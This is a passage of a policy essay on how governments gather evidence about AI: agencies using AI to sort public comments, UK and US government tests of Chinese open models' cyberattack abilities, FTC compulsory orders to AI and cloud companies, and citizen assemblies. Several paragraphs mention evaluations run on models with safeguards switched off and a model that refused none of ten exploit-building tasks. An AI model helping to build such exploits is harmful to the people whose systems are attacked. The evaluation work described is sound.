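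At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which carries the opening of a Bloomberg Environment report, gives two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

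Agencies use AI to read submissions mainly to reduce their workload. The White House's AI Action Plan also told them to adopt AI faster so that they could serve the public more efficiently. Reducing workload is a good reason if it lets experts such as toxicologists spend less time sorting form letters and more time on the comments that need their expertise.

Critics point out that the law requires reasoned decision-making, but people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar worry that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

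This objection is stronger when AI helps to make the decision than when it only sorts letters. A tired official may not be able to explain why a letter was misfiled either, and the agency can still give its own reasons for the rule. The more practical danger is that the agency fails to answer a significant comment because nobody saw it. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court halted the plan over one poorly answered objection. A tool that labels letters only as for or against would not alert officials to such an objection.

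An agency could reduce this danger by publishing its instructions to the model, the label the model gave each comment and the results of its checks. Commenters could then see how their letters had been classified and object before the final rule. Agencies are not always open about their AI tools. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes a dispute over the release of EPA's assessments of its high-impact AI tools, although those tools may be unrelated to comments.

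Better guidance may follow. In April 2026 ACUS sought a consultant for a project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October ACUS published a request for information on how agencies process comments.

### Faster processing and better understanding

Software can count supporters and opponents quickly. Two groups analysed comments on the federal grants rule in July 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that 94 percent of comments opposed the rule and 6 percent supported it. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and the news outlet STAT used a language model and found about 95 percent opposed and 1 percent in favour, according to the Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026). The groups may have analysed different sets of comments, which could explain the difference in support.

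Both analyses show overwhelming opposition among the people who wrote in. Officials can now get this political information much faster. But they can't learn from it which clause would stop a laboratory from finishing an experiment, or whether the people who predict this are right.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions if their incentives stay the same. This is easy to imagine with public comments. A model could draft a polite, well-organised answer to every point in a docket, and the agency might be safer in court even if none of its staff understood the subject any better.

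An agency could test machine-written summaries by giving one team of officials a summary and another team the comments themselves, then asking both to list the faults in the draft rule. If the team with the summary found the same faults in a tenth of the time, the tool would be well worth using. If that team missed faults that only one or two people had raised, the agency would have saved time but learned less. The agency could also use the software to search for claims that contradict its own analysis, and have staff phone the people who made them.

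## What agencies learn by testing, compulsory requests and citizen panels

Officials can learn from submissions only what someone chose to send. They can also test AI systems themselves, order companies to answer questions, or ask a randomly chosen group of citizens for their views.

### Testing models

In 2024, commenters gave NTIA estimates, ranging from six to 18 months, of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured this lag for cyberattacks. AISI staff tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They gave each model 70 short tasks, some of which normally require a person with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. They also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would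 take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. It got as far on the network as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap with closed models had been six to ten months.

This doesn't prove any of NTIA's commenters wrong, because they wrote two years earlier, about models in general. AISI also gives less weight to the network result, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. But a comment letter could hardly have supplied the figure, because someone had to run the same tests on rival companies' models, and those companies had an interest in the answer.

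The computing for one attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Paying the specialists who build the networks and interpret the results presumably costs more.

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the developer, Z.ai, had published no results on cyber abilities or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack but had no openly malicious purpose. In a letter to officials, Z.ai could have truthfully reported the first result and left out the second.

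Testing also let CAISI check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI wrote its own software test and has kept it unpublished so that developers cannot train models on the answers. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on this test than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI isn't a neutral judge of Chinese models, because its work is meant to advance "American leadership in AI". But AISI has less of a stake, and on its short cyber tasks it matched GLM-5.2 to the same US model as CAISI did.

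The choice of test matters more. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. Both figures may be right, but an official who saw only one might plan for the wrong delay. Results also go out of date quickly. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, has already outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

### What testers need from companies

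CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because anyone can download the model. The leading US models are closed, and to measure what they could do, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Officials therefore depend on developers for the tests that matter most, and a company that supplies such a version voluntarily can stop doing so.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

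Even with full cooperation, 30 days is not long. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's report includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the report took at least a month to finish. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders can't judge what officials have learned under it.

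Tests also reveal little about how a developer built a model. An official could test a finished model at length without learning how the developer used AI to build it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to be required to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Orders that companies must answer

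The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to answer written questions even when it has no specific case against them. In January 2024 it sent such orders to the three largest cloud computing companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet) and to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to understand the deals in which the cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in the developers.

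The FTC demanded the agreements, documents explaining why the companies had made them, and details such as the topics of their regular meetings. Staff published their findings a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The deals also gave the investors access to the developers' financial data and to information on how their models performed.

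Journalists had already reported some of this, but the contracts let staff confirm it and fill in the gaps. The best evidence that the FTC learned something comes from *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. Holyoak (2025) rejected the report's section on how the deals might affect competition, but still credited the report with "a more granular understanding than previously available".

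The order covered only three partnerships, and the companies' answers stopped in September 2024, two months before Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic. The FTC also had to combine or anonymise confidential material, so readers can't check much of the analysis.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Its *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers.

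Some of the questions require companies to disclose information they would leave out of a reply to an open RFI. For each month and age group, companies must report how long people spend with the chatbot, including the time at the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile matters because an average can look harmless even if one teenager in 20 talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. Companies must also list every safety measure they considered or tested before release, say whether they adopted it and, if not, explain why.

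A company that receives such an order can't stay silent. In the theory of disclosure, the option of silence is the main problem when officials don't know what evidence exists. A company that cannot answer fully must explain why. But the FTC can get only information the company already has. If a developer never studied how its chatbot affects lonely 13-year-olds, it has no results to hand over, and the agency would have to run or commission the study.

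More than a year after sending the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the chatbot study. Its staff may have learned a great deal, but California's legislature did not wait for the results. It passed a bill on companion chatbots the same day the FTC announced its study, according to DLA Piper (2025).

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the risks that AI companies' products pose to consumers, as reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). Testimony would let officials ask follow-up questions, though executives will probably answer more cautiously when they fear a penalty.

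### Why choose people at random?

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a random sample of the population and draw members by lottery from those who accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives typical figures of 10,000 to 30,000 invitations for a panel of about 100 that meets for around 20 days. This takes about 2,000 days of members' time, plus the time of experts and staff. A deliberative poll is a related method that measures participants' opinions before and after discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question competing experts.

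An open call finds people who know or care a lot about a subject, while a random panel estimates what the whole population would think if it had time to study the question. In the earlier invented example of illustrators and office workers, a random panel of 200 would include about two illustrators, so its votes would reflect the true balance of opinion much better than the letters did. But if only ten of the 50,000 illustrators knew of a fault in the opt-out system, the panel would almost certainly include none of them, whereas an open call might reach all ten.

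*Democratising AI* (2023) recommends random selection for AI policy because it reduces self-selection. Some self-selection remains because people can decline the invitation, but organisers can adjust the lottery so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age and education.

California's 2026 consultation on AI and work selected participants only partly at random. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), any resident could sign up online, answer questions and suggest what the government should do. A smaller group, meant to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas in live forums. The California Office of Data and Innovation explains in *California wants to hear from you on AI* that this group would be chosen by lottery from people who had already taken part and wanted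 to continue. It could therefore include workers as different as nurses and lorry drivers, but would still miss the views of their colleagues who have no interest in discussing AI.

The state published the results in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy. It is too early to see an effect, and the state's main AI safety law dates from the year before the results. A 2026 bill described by the California Legislature would require the programme to report what happened after each year's discussions, which would make any effect easier to trace.

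A forum on AI chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford University is a better example of a measured change in views. People who didn't use chatbots were at first much less willing than users to accept offensive answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after the discussions, as both moved towards each other. Participants evidently listened to each other, but the forum advised a company, so it provides little evidence of how panels affect government policy.

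Participants' views could also change because of the news that week. To rule this out, organisers need a control group that answers the same questions without taking part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 poll based on Colorado's AI law. The poll compared 202 participants across the US with a control group of 273. With 202 people, chance can shift a result by about seven percentage points either way, and for the 52 participants from Colorado, by about 14 points.

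Some effects of deliberation last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues brought together more than 500 randomly selected US voters to discuss five issues, none of them AI policy. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions differed significantly from those of a control group. But a lasting change isn't necessarily an improvement. The organisers choose the briefing materials and the experts, so an incumbent that supplied most of either could influence a panel.

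### How the methods compare

| Method | What it reveals best | Time taken in the cases above | Main cost | Dependence on companies' goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Practical obstacles, personal experience, faults in a draft | Usually weeks to months for replies | Reading, such as 80 officials for UK copyright | High for facts that only companies hold |
| Government testing | What a model can do and whether its safeguards work | At least a month for GLM-5.2 | Specialist staff and computing | Low for open models, high for closed ones |
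| Compulsory orders | Contracts, usage figures, rejected safety measures | 45 days for chatbot companies to answer, a year to a report on partnerships | Legal and staff time on both sides | Low, but limited to what companies know |
| Random panels | What people would accept after hearing the arguments | About 20 days of meetings for an assembly, plus recruitment | Participants' time, experts and organisers | Low, unless companies supply the briefing |

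### Whether to restrict open model weights

Testing can help a government decide whether to restrict the release of powerful open models. It can show whether a model could help someone attack a company's network, and how much more it would help than models people can already download. AISI's results also suggest that if the gap between open and closed models stays the same, defenders have roughly four to seven months to prepare before an open model matches today's best closed ones.

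A compulsory order could make a US developer hand over any records it has of how people misused its earlier open models. Such orders would help less with the models that AISI and CAISI tested, because a company in Beijing has little reason to answer the FTC. For the same reason, a US restriction might not keep such models off the internet, and no test or panel can settle how foreign developers would respond.

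Officials would also have to decide how much useful research and cheap software to give up for a lower risk of a serious attack. That is partly a question of values. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could consider it after seeing the test results, while a count of letters would mostly show which side had organised better.

The government would still not know who depends on open models. A hospital, for example, may run one on its own servers because it cannot send patients' records to an outside company. AISI's staff know that private hosting is an advantage of open models, but not which hospitals rely on it or what switching would cost them. An open call suits this problem because hospitals can respond without officials having to identify them first.

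The same is true of people whom AI has harmed. For *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. A laboratory can measure how easily an open model produces a deepfake, but it can't find out what happened when a woman asked a website to remove one, or whether the police helped. Personal accounts don't show how common the harm is, so officials would also need a survey or complaint records.

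Consultation is also good for finding mistakes in a draft. If officials copied the size threshold from the 2023 executive order, for example, a biologist could point out that it would miss small but risky models such as Evo.
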